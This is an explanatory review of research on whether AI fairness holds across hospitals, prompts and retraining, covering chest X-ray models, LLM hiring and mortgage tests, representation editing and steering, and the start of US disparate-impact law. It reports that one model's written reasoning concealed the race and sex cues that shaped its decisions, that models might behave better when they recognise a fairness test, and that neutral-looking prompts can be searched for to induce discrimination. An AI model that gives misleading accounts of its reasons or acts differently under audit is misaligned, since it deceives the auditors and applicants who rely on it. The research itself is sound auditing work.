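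How much a model needs an attribute depends on the task. In Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, removing linear information about sex or race barely changed average accuracy, while removing it for age lowered accuracy more. The attribute also has to be associated with the disease itself, not only with recorded cases. If one group has fewer recorded cases only because doctors test its members less often, a model that learns this association will miss sick people in that group.

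The tweets that Shen and colleagues used are an example. African American English was associated with happy tweets in the training data but not in the test data, so dialect didn't help predict mood in the test data. Mixing the groups' representations narrowed the gap and raised accuracy from 72% to 76%.

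## Do models that look fair stay fair on a new population?

The people a hospital or bank serves can differ from those in a model's training data, just as the tweets in Shen and colleagues' test data differed from the training data. Researchers call this a distribution shift. A model can pass a fairness audit on one population and fail it on another, and its internal use of race or sex may be part of the reason.

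### When base rates change

Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women at a hospital have a disease. A model uses each patient's apparent sex to set a lower threshold for flagging women. It flags 70% of sick women and 20% of healthy women, but 60% of sick men and 10% of healthy men. Out of every 100 patients of each sex, it flags 7 + 18 = 25 women and 18 + 7 = 25 men, so it satisfies demographic parity.

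A new hospital, where 20% of each sex has the disease, installs the same model. The model still needs less evidence to flag a woman than a man, but there is no longer a difference in disease rates to offset. The table compares this model with one that flags 60% of sick patients and 20% of healthy patients, regardless of sex.

| Flagged, per 100 patients | Men, home hospital | Women, home hospital | Men, new hospital | Women, new hospital |
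|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bar for women | 25 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Same error rates for both sexes | 32 | 24 | 28 | 28 |

The model with equal error rates was designed to satisfy equalized odds, not parity, and it does so at both the home hospital and the new one.

Parikh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Matching the groups' representations within each outcome survives a change in base rates, and overall matching generally doesn't. In the new population, the representations *z* of group *a* have the distribution

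*Q(z | a) = π<sub>a</sub> · P(z | sick, a) + (1 − π<sub>a</sub>) · P(z | healthy, a)*

where *π<sub>a</sub>* is the share of the group that is now sick. The two *P* terms carry over from the old population. If they were the same for both groups before, they still are. Overall matching made only the weighted sum the same, and changing the weights changes the sum.

The proof assumes that the model stays fixed and that, within each group, the data for sick patients follow the same distribution as before, as do the data for healthy patients. Only the proportions of sick and healthy patients may change, which is quite restrictive. Parikh and colleagues suggest updated diagnostic criteria as a possible cause of a change in these proportions, but new criteria would probably also alter what a typical diagnosed patient looks like, which would break the assumption.

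The assumption holds by design in their experiment because they changed the base rates by deleting cases from tabular data. They trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. With overall matching, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With within-class matching, the equalized odds gap stayed small (0.05 at the start and 0.03 at the end), while the demographic parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

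None of this requires looking inside the model. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows that equalized odds transfers exactly under this kind of shift, because each group's error rates don't depend on how many of its members are sick. A model that openly applied a separate cutoff to each sex would also keep its equal error rates.

Error rates can change when the images change. Suppose the home hospital's old X-ray machine makes disease look fainter in women, which lowers their scores by two points, and the model has learned to add two points for anyone who looks female. Its error rates are then equal for women and men. A better machine at a new hospital doesn't lower women's scores, but the model still adds the two points, so healthy women there get more false alarms than healthy men. An audit of outputs at the home hospital would have found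 nothing wrong, but resetting the model's encoding of sex would have exposed the adjustment.

### Testing Boston's models elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether fairness carries over between real hospitals. (This is the published version of *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*.) They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, with every combination of:

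- four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, a collapsed lung, or no finding
- four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex combined with race
- six training methods, including ordinary training, resampling, a method that focuses on the worst-served group, and two adversarial methods
- 12 choices of settings such as the learning rate, with three random starts each

They then tested the models on five other collections, two from Maryland and one each from California, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness as the gap in underdiagnosis rates between two groups, such as Black and White patients, or patients over 80 and patients under 40. Within the Boston data, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

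For each model, the team compared a linear probe's AUC for the attribute with the fairness gap. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

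The correlations are strong, but the p-values imply that each one uses only about 25 to 35 data points, not thousands of models. The models also share their training data, and something else may drive both quantities. For example, a model that has learned less from the images overall may encode age less and also treat age groups more alike. The team excluded models with an AUC below 0.7 for the disease, which limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

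On Boston patients, ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other, and some models corrected with fairness methods closed that gap at a similar AUC. But among models predicting "no finding", those with smaller underdiagnosis gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85 depending on the attribute.

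### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Models that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on the external data:

| Correlation between home and external gaps | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
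| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

For pleural effusion and age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98, so a developer could safely have picked the model that was fairest in Boston. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

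A model trained in the other direction, on California's CheXpert, shows how a gap can appear. At home its false-positive rate for "no finding" was almost the same for women and men. In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The team uses a simple identity to break down such results:

*new gap = old gap + change for women − change for men*

A developer who only tests at home sees only the old gap.

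Changing base rates can't be the whole explanation, since they alone would not have broken equalized odds. When the team balanced age, race and disease rates in the Boston test data, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained. The images also clearly differ between hospitals.

However, some of the instability may come from the team setting thresholds separately for each dataset, since moving a threshold can change a gap even if the scores stay the same. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising the threshold so that 5% of group A's healthy patients exceed it, instead of 20%, would shrink the gap in false alarms from 9 percentage points to 4.

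They also merged the five external collections for their main comparisons. If the age mix in the test data matches that of the full collections, the larger of the two Maryland collections supplies about 40% of the images of patients aged 18 to 40 but under 2% of images of patients over 80. An age gap in the merged data may therefore be partly a gap between hospitals. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all their hospitals, AUC differed significantly by race for 40 of their 117 chest X-ray models, but it did not for any model within either of the two hospitals that recorded race.

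### Choosing the model that encodes least

If home fairness is an unreliable guide, a developer with no data from the new hospital needs some other way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules as follows:

1. Keep only models whose AUC for the disease at home is close to that of the best ordinary model.
2. Pick one of them using home data alone, for example the model with the smallest fairness gap or the one whose representation reveals the attribute least.
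3. Measure the chosen model's fairness gap on an external collection.
4. Subtract the gap of the fairest available model, which a developer could identify only by looking at the external data.
5. Average the result over 42 settings, each a combination of collection, task and attribute.

Choosing the model that encoded the protected attribute least gave fairer results on the external data than choosing the model that looked fairest on the original data. In a related comparison of six training methods, adversarial training gave the smallest fairness gaps on the external data.

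Yang and colleagues show the size of these advantages only in a plot. Their text gives p-values as small as 10<sup>−117</sup>, which greatly overstate the evidence. The team used a rank-sum test, which checks how consistently the values in one list fall below those in another. With 42 results in each list, an exact test can't give a p-value below about 6 × 10<sup>−25</sup>, even if every value in one list is lower than every value in the other. The team must therefore have compared longer lists, almost certainly the 1,000 bootstrap averages for each rule. Bootstrap averages come from redrawing the same data at random with replacement, so they show how uncertain a result is but add no new observations.

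If that reading is right, we can convert each p-value into the chance that a random bootstrap average for one option is better than a random bootstrap average for the other. If the options did not differ, that chance would be 50%.

| Comparison | Reported p-value | Chance that one bootstrap average beats the other |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probe accuracy vs smallest home gap | 10<sup>−93</sup> | 76% |
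| Lowest probe AUC vs smallest home gap | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 59% |
| Adversarial vs ordinary training | 2 × 10<sup>−117</sup> | 80% |

With 10,000 bootstrap averages instead of 1,000, the p-value in the top row would fall below 10<sup>−900</sup>, even with no additional patients. If the two rules' averages were independent, a 76% chance would correspond to an ordinary p-value of about 0.24, which isn't significant. They aren't independent, because the team tested both rules on the same patients, so a setting-by-setting comparison might give stronger evidence. The team doesn't report one.

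The advantage also seems modest. In MIT's own account of the research, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton writes that the adversarially trained models showed "slightly more fairness" on new patients than models trained to help the worst-served group.

The evidence on race is even more limited. CheXpert is the only external collection that records race, so only 8 of the 42 settings cover race, and all 8 test the same move from Boston to California.

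The smallest home gap might also be a poor guide because fairness gaps are noisy, especially for small groups. A developer who compares many models and picks the one with the smallest gap will tend to pick one whose gap is small partly by chance. In Lotfinia and colleagues' Boston data, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 4 points between the racial groups' false-positive rates. A probe's score depends on all the patients, so it is probably less noisy. Choosing the model that encodes the attribute least could therefore work better even if encoding had nothing to do with why models fail.

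### Can encoding predict unfairness without causing it?

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that encoding doesn't explain unfairness. Kim and colleagues, who also used Boston X-rays, found no sign that models depending more on race had larger racial gaps. DINOv2, a model pretrained on everyday images, tied for depending most on race but had the smallest racial gap in AUC, at 0.056. A model pretrained on chest X-rays depended on race least and had one of the larger gaps, at 0.083. In their limited check on CheXpert patients, removing race again made almost no difference to accuracy and left a racial gap.

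Part of the disagreement may arise because the two teams compared different kinds of models. Yang and colleagues trained many versions of one network from start to finish. A version that relies on apparent age as a shortcut has to encode age, so among otherwise similar networks, stronger encoding may result from greater reliance. Kim and colleagues compared frozen models with different architectures and training data. Those models may encode race more or less strongly for many reasons unrelated to how a diagnostic classifier uses it.

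The teams also measured different gaps, Yang and colleagues in error rates at a threshold and Kim and colleagues mainly in AUC. A shortcut that shifts all of one group's scores, as in the bell-curve example, would change that group's error rates but not its AUC.

Parikh and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the findings. They accept that models can learn demographic shortcuts, and say that all their ordinary models encoded more demographic information than accurate prediction needed. They also suspect that trying to remove an attribute can help by limiting what a model learns in general, even when the attribute remains recoverable. That could explain why adversarial training succeeded in the external tests, even though much of the information about sex remained after it in their own experiments.

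Which information is excessive depends on why it predicts the disease. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* proposes that an expert draw a causal diagram and decide which routes from group to outcome are fair. Under this proposal, the fairest model is the one that would perform best on a dataset without the unfair routes, even if that dataset is hypothetical. Age might predict an enlarged heart because hearts change with age, or because one hospital sends its older patients for X-rays only when they are very ill. A model that learned this referral pattern would probably fail elsewhere. A probe for age can't distinguish these two reasons, since age is detectable in both cases.

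So low encoding could be a useful sign that a model will stay fair without being the cause. To test whether it is the cause, researchers would need to change only the group information a model encodes and compare its error rates at a new hospital before and after the change.

### Later tests

No later study seems to have repeated the 42-setting experiment, though several are relevant to parts of it. Askari and Golnari offer partial support, because erasing demographic information narrowed age gaps on CheXpert. But they both erased the information and tested the classifiers within that collection, so their result doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to another hospital. They also trained classifiers without erasure on the larger Maryland collection, where the pattern of fairness gaps was so different that they didn't pool the two collections' fairness results.

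Unfairness can also persist across populations. The 2025 study of CheXzero by Yang, Liu and colleagues found consistent demographic bias in international datasets. A model that fails a fairness audit on its original population may well fail on a new one, although passing that audit does little to guarantee fairness elsewhere.

Outside medicine, the evidence is mostly about the shift itself. Parikh and colleagues' tabular experiments confirm the theory for artificial changes in base rates. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) provides a large collection of face images from several visual domains, which differ more than the domains in earlier face datasets. The collection is well suited to testing whether low encoding predicts fairness in a new domain. However, the paper deliberately ignores the domains when it compares fairness methods by age, gender and race, so it doesn't test this.

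### Auditing for a population nobody has seen

An auditor can also anticipate a shift without probing the model's representations, by calculating how unfair the outputs could become if the population changed by a limited amount. Suppose the model that uses a lower threshold for women is moved to a hospital where each sex's disease rate could be up to 5 points higher or lower than at the home hospital. The largest possible parity gap is 5 points, which occurs when 25% of men and 15% of women are sick, or when 35% of men and 5% of women are. The auditor can work this out from the model's error rates alone.

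*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) extends this idea to much more general shifts. It bounds the worst unfairness across all populations within a chosen distance of the audited data. This distance measures how far the data points would have to move to turn one population into the other. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness itself as stability when the mix of groups changes. Its approach doesn't require developers to know the new population in advance.

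These methods weaken the claim that only internal inspection can warn of future unfairness, but they have limits. The certificate in *From Fragile to Certified* holds only if the recorded outcomes and group labels are correct, and only for populations within the chosen distance. A hospital with a different X-ray machine and sicker patients may fall outside that distance.

The hospital can also test the model on its own patients, as Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the Boston study, recommends in Trafton's article. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration didn't require external validation of clinical AI models, so a hospital couldn't assume that anyone had tested a model on data other than its developer's.

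A local test needs enough patients from each group, and it has to count patients rather than images. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients at random, so that any racial gap was due to chance. They found a significant gap in false-positive rates 52% of the time when they treated every image as independent, but 5% of the time when they resampled whole patients.

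## Does bias return when a language model's prompt or weights change?

A hospital uses an X-ray model on new patients, but the model's task stays the same. A firm that screens job applicants with a language model can also change the task, because it writes the prompt, which contains the model's instructions. It may also be able to retrain the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations. A fairness audit tests one set of weights with a limited set of prompts, so a model could pass and then start treating groups differently when somebody edits the prompt.

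### Adding an employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well language models stay fair when the prompt changes. They gave 111 IT résumés names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

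The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one open-weight model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps across the main tests reached about 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

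Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap. The gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent group. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one case it recommended "Tamika Williams" despite a government background and an unpolished résumé, then gave those same features as reasons to reject "Todd Baker", whose résumé was otherwise identical. An employer who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing suspicious.

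Some of the increase in the gap probably comes from the lower acceptance rate. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompts and 40% with the realistic ones, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to favour anyone. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve and Black candidates get a fixed bonus, a bonus large enough to cause an 11-point gap at 40% acceptance would cause a gap of about 6 points at 87%. The measured gap was only 2 points, so the company details seem to have done more than make the model stricter. But a test in which the model accepts most candidates can hide much of its bias, even if nothing else about the model changes.

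Other research suggests that telling a model to be fair is unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in Japanese-language hiring tests even when the prompt told them to ignore names and gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them, and that two changes to the prompt didn't fix this. The direction of bias can also change with wording. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in a job advert can lead models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit can disadvantage them.

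### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the open-weight models' representations with a method called affine concept editing. For each attribute and each layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios involving people from two groups, and calculate each group's average representation.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. Call this direction *u*.
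3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and let *b* be the midpoint.
4. When the model processes a real résumé, move each representation *v* along *u* until it reaches the midpoint:

*v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u*

Here *⟨v, u⟩* is the distance of *v* along *u*. The team made this edit for race and gender together, in every layer and at every token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose a representation has two numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and that group A averages (3, 3) and group B averages (1, 1). The difference is (2, 2), which becomes (2, 1) after dividing by the standard deviations, so *u* points in the direction of (2, 1). The edit moves A's average to (1.8, 2.4) and B's to (2.2, 1.6), both of which are 2.68 units along *u*, the same as the midpoint of the original averages.

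The averages still differ, whereas LEACE would have made them equal. Affine concept editing can therefore make decisions fairer without fully erasing the attribute.

A simpler method removes the component along *u*, which sets *b* to zero. But zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. In early tests, this method worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

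Moving representations to the midpoint reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when race was less obvious. The team replaced the names on résumés with membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that preference, even though the team had derived the edit from other data. This is fairly good evidence that the edit affects something more general than the models' responses to particular names.

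The effect on general ability was small for most models. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the share of candidates the models accepted when given realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
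| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain this model's 13.5-point rise. Raising White candidates to the rate for Black candidates would increase the average by half the racial gap, and raising men to the rate for women would add half the gender gap. Even if both gaps were 12 points, the total increase would be only 12 points.

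### A race subspace that didn't travel well

Earlier work with smaller models was less encouraging. Nguyen and Tan (*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, 2025) gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B fictional university and job applications with names that suggested the applicant's race. Gemma admitted 62% of university applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names, the opposite of the pattern in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. Instructions not to discriminate often backfired. One more than doubled Gemma's bias score in hiring, and several led it to reject every applicant.

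The team looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that carries information about race. To test a candidate subspace, they took one applicant's representation and replaced the part inside the subspace with the corresponding part from another applicant:

*h′ = P<sup>⊥</sup>h<sub>target</sub> + Ph<sub>source</sub>*

The matrix *P* keeps the part inside the subspace, and *P<sup>⊥</sup>* keeps the rest. An algorithm adjusted the subspace until swapping the part inside it changed decisions in the same way as swapping the applicants' names. For Gemma, the two kinds of swap led to the same decision up to 85% of the time.

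To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of Gemma's activations inside the subspace with its average across races. This lowered Gemma's bias score by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Editing a subspace found with admissions data also reduced bias in hiring. But when they presented the same kind of admissions data as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the edit cut the admission rate from 41% to 4%.

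Stating the applicant's race outright also changed the original bias. Without any edit, Gemma admitted 19% of White applicants and 71% of Latino applicants. Averaging within the race subspace narrowed this gap, but averaging the entire representation narrowed it almost as much, so the improvement may not have depended much on the subspace.

These results may look worse than Karvonen and Marks's partly because of the subspace the team used. The team chose it for its effect on decisions and applied it at the last token, just before the model answers yes or no. It also had 500 dimensions out of 2,048, so it could easily include information about the decision itself as well as race. Karvonen and Marks used only one direction per attribute in each layer and found it without looking at decisions. Their models were also about four to thirteen times larger, so we can't tell how much of the difference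 comes from the method.

### Equal mortgage approvals

The hiring models became biased when the prompt changed. Tripathy and Buckmann, of the Bank of England, asked whether a model that already makes fair decisions contains racial information that could make its decisions unfair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a name associated with Black or White Americans. Gemma-3 12B approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It treated the two applications differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

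The team then subtracted the average representation of the White-name applications from that of the Black-name applications. The length of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, and fell to about 8 in the last.

They interpret the growth as the model amplifying racial information. However, the difference was about 1% of the size of the whole representation both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and near its peak at layer 46. Most of the growth between those layers therefore seems to come from the whole representation getting larger.

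Next came activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal states while it runs:

*h′ = h + αμ*

Here *μ* is the average difference between Black-name and White-name applications, and *α* is the strength. A strength of 1 adds the average effect of changing the name. Tripathy and Buckmann used strengths from 5 to 40. Since *μ* is about 1% as large as the representation, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large.

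At that strength, adding *μ* in the middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for White-name applicants into denials. Subtracting *μ* from Black-name applications had much less effect, and hardly any denials became approvals whether *μ* was added or subtracted. The team concludes that the model has a hidden bias that works mainly one way.

A simpler explanation would cover most of this pattern: adding *μ* makes approval less likely, and subtracting it makes approval more likely. If so, adding it would turn some approvals into denials but no denials into approvals, and subtracting it wouldn't turn any approvals into denials. The only unexpected result is that subtracting it didn't turn more Black-name denials into approvals. Perhaps many of those applicants had such poor credit that even a large shift toward approval wasn't enough.

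Results from the other models make a common racial stereotype a less likely explanation. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering was most effective on Black-name applications, the reverse of the result for Gemma-3. Steering produced no reliable reversals in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's answers became incoherent at the layers where steering had an effect.

### What a model can be made to do

A version of the earlier hiring model with a much smaller penalty for group B computes *q* − 0.05*g* and interviews everyone who scores above 5.5. Qualification scores are whole numbers, so group membership never changes a decision. An applicant from B with a qualification score of 6 still gets 5.95 and an interview. But if we raise *g* from 1 to 40, that applicant's score falls to 4, which is too low for an interview. By the earlier definition, the model uses *g* if we allow any value, but not if we allow only values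 that real applicants have. The second reading is more relevant to fairness in ordinary use.

Real networks are less predictable than this formula, so a large push could trigger a calculation that normal inputs never trigger. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these calculations hidden pathways. They can make an intervention appear to reveal how a model works when it has made the model do something new.

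Liu and Chen (2026) tested this danger in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all their ordinary test sentences. When they searched for interventions that would switch a model's choice between "he" and "she", most of the successful ones relied mainly on the planted pathways (81% to 100% for three of the four kinds of pathway). Nguyen and Tan used the same kind of search method to find race subspaces.

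Results were more reassuring in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units being unusually active. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task when Liu and Chen deliberately excluded the directions that normally carry the answer. They also multiplied average group differences by at most 5, so their results don't show whether steering at a strength of 40 is safe to interpret.

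As a control in the mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and changed far fewer decisions. This supports the claim that the two sets of names differ systematically inside the model. It doesn't show that racial content explains the original vector's larger effect, because Tripathy and Buckmann don't report matching the vectors' lengths. A vector one-fifth as long, applied at the same strength, shifts the model's internal state only one-fifth as far.

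Vector length could also explain why adding the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 reversed every approval at a strength of only 10. The team takes this result as evidence that later layers still contain racial information that affects decisions. But the layer-46 vector is much longer than the one from layer 24, and they don't describe correcting for that either. Random vectors of equal length, or vectors for another detail such as the applicant's county, would be a better comparison.

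### New instructions and retrained weights

Tripathy and Buckmann also made the mortgage model biased without steering. They used a second language model to search for reworded instructions that would lower approvals for applicants with Black-associated names, and it found some that didn't mention race. On new applications, the gap in approval rates ranged from about 2 to 28 percentage points across four searches. Slightly retraining the model to deny these applicants also made it biased, at very little cost.

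Both results reveal a security problem. Someone who controls a lender's prompt could discriminate using instructions that look neutral, and an audit of the original prompt wouldn't catch it.

The prompt searches and the retraining are weaker evidence that the model already had a racial bias that could return. Both rewarded a racial gap, and any sufficiently flexible model that can read names can learn to reject some of them. The team could have tested whether race is special by trying to make the model reject an arbitrary list of names or applicants from one county. If that were just as easy, the retraining would mainly show that the model can learn. The prompt searches are somewhat more informative because they left the weights unchanged, but they need the same comparison.

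Orgad and colleagues had tested a less deliberate way for bias to return. They froze everything except the output layer in their occupation models, including the ones trained to reduce gender bias, and retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced data. The table gives the earlier scores for how easily a probe could extract gender, and the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gender gap in true-positive rates.

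| Earlier training data | Probe score | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Most of the improvement from discarding examples disappeared with the new output layer. The representations still contained the gender information, and the new layer learned to use it from the unbalanced data. The team also trained an output layer on balanced data while leaving the underlying language model unchanged. That alone reduced the correlation to 0.15, so all of that reduction came from the output layer.

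Orgad and colleagues argue that a probe can reveal when fairness is superficial in this way. Across their occupation models, the probe score explained 5% of the variation in this correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards. Bias didn't return on every measure, though. A calibration-style measure of bias fell from 9.5 in the original model to 1.2 after the team discarded examples to balance the data, and it rose only to 1.3 when they retrained the output layer.

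Some researchers suspect that alignment works like the fairer output layer, suppressing bias that a language model learned earlier. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) gives this idea some support. Models shown images of florists or nurses whose gender was unclear often encoded them as female, yet called them male when forced to choose. They declined to assign a gender when the question was open-ended. The mismatch between encoding and answer existed before alignment, and alignment made it larger.

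Hiring decisions complicate this account, because one study suggests that alignment created much of the bias in them. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the ten models compared before and after alignment, alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times larger and the penalty for disability about two and a half times larger.

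But the models had barely responded to qualifications before alignment either. Alignment made the weights on qualifications roughly 3.4 to 4.5 times larger. Relative to qualifications, the effects of being female or Black grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the effect of disability shrank. Alignment seems to have taught the models to distinguish between candidates in general, including by demographic details. The mortgage study can't show whether its model was biased before instruction training, because the version of Gemma-3 without that training approved every application.

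### Auditing internals as well as outputs

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators add an internal check to output audits, an approach they call dual-layer testing. A company selling a model would have to show that adding the difference between demographic groups at important layers doesn't systematically change decisions.

One reason to look inside a model is that nobody can test every prompt. Karvonen and Marks found gaps between demographic groups that depended on combinations of a company's description, the required answer format and how selective the job was. Their edit to the model's internals reduced these gaps in every combination they tried. They also note that a model might recognise a fairness test and behave better during it, which would be hard to detect from outputs alone.

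Checking a model's internal representations also makes sense when other developers will reuse them. A recruiter might buy a model for one purpose and attach a new output layer for another, much as Orgad and colleagues did. Some systems search or sort using a model's representations directly, so aligning its written answers offers little protection against bias.

Internal measurements can produce false alarms. In FairGap, the recommendation benchmark by Lu and colleagues, changes in representations were only weakly related to changes in recommendations, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.22 across attributes and product types. Output audits may miss something, as the team argues, or the internal score may be a poor measure of what affects users.

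That score depends heavily on where researchers read the representation. These are the results for one Llama model recommending films to men and women:

| Where the team read the representation | Average internal change | Correlation with output change |
|---|---|---|
| The words stating the user's gender | 0.040 | −0.24 |
| The last token of the prompt | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| An average over the whole prompt | 0.00005 | 0.18 |

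The first score is more than 800 times the third, and the correlation changes sign. An auditor who chose a different row could reach a different verdict on the same model.

Lu and colleagues also count users whose recommendations stayed fairly stable while the representation moved comparatively far. With the cutoffs set at the median of each kind of change, 23% of users in one test fell into this category. But if the two kinds of change were unrelated, 25% would, however small the internal changes were, so a count like this can't establish that a model has a hidden fairness problem.

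Reducing the internal score can make outputs less consistent. When the team deleted the gender direction from two Qwen models, the average internal change fell in all three tests, by as much as 87%, but the recommendations for men and women became more different each time. In one test, the output difference rose from 0.36 to 0.76. An auditor who looked only at the internal score would have recorded an improvement. The larger output differences may be because the deletion made the models erratic, as it did with Gemma-3 in Karvonen and Marks's early tests.

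Output audits can raise false alarms too. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models that rank résumés against job adverts. After names were changed to signal a different race or gender, about 46% of the top five résumés dropped out of the top five. But typos, missing line breaks and switching to another name from the same demographic group sometimes changed the rankings by a similar amount. Without these comparisons, an auditor could mistake general instability for discrimination. An internal audit needs similar controls, and Lu and colleagues don't report any for FairGap.

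Lack of access is another obstacle. Karvonen and Marks used prompts alone to find bias in commercial models, but they could edit only open-weight models. A bank that rents a closed model can't inspect its representations, so it would have to rely on the developer or on an outside evaluator allowed to inspect them.

A regulator would also have to choose how strongly to steer. Gemma-3 would fail the mortgage test at a strength of 40. At a strength of 1, steering has roughly the same effect as changing the applicant's name, which a matched-pair audit can do without access to the weights. Llama 3.1 might pass at high strengths only because it stops giving coherent answers.

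An internal test would be much more useful if its results on one prompt could predict bias on another. To look for such a signal, Karvonen and Marks used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's representations into simpler features, and identified features related to race and gender. Models whose decisions these features influenced more seemed to become more biased with realistic prompts. But they tested only a few models and could have analysed the data in many ways, and the approach didn't reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. Tripathy and Buckmann applied similar tools to their mortgage model and found no features that clearly represented race, even though steering with the difference between Black and White names could reverse the model's decisions.

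## Does United States law judge the reasons for a decision or its results?

Whether an employer or lender has to worry about what its model encodes depends on which kind of discrimination the law prohibits. US law recognises two main kinds. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, so courts examine the reasons for a decision. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, so courts start from the results. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to abandon disparate impact wherever it can.

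### Four Supreme Court cases

Disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had openly kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, took effect in July 1965, the company dropped that policy but began requiring two aptitude tests for its better jobs, on top of a high-school diploma. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate in these requirements. The Supreme Court still ruled against Duke Power, because the company couldn't show that the diploma or the tests were related to doing the jobs well.

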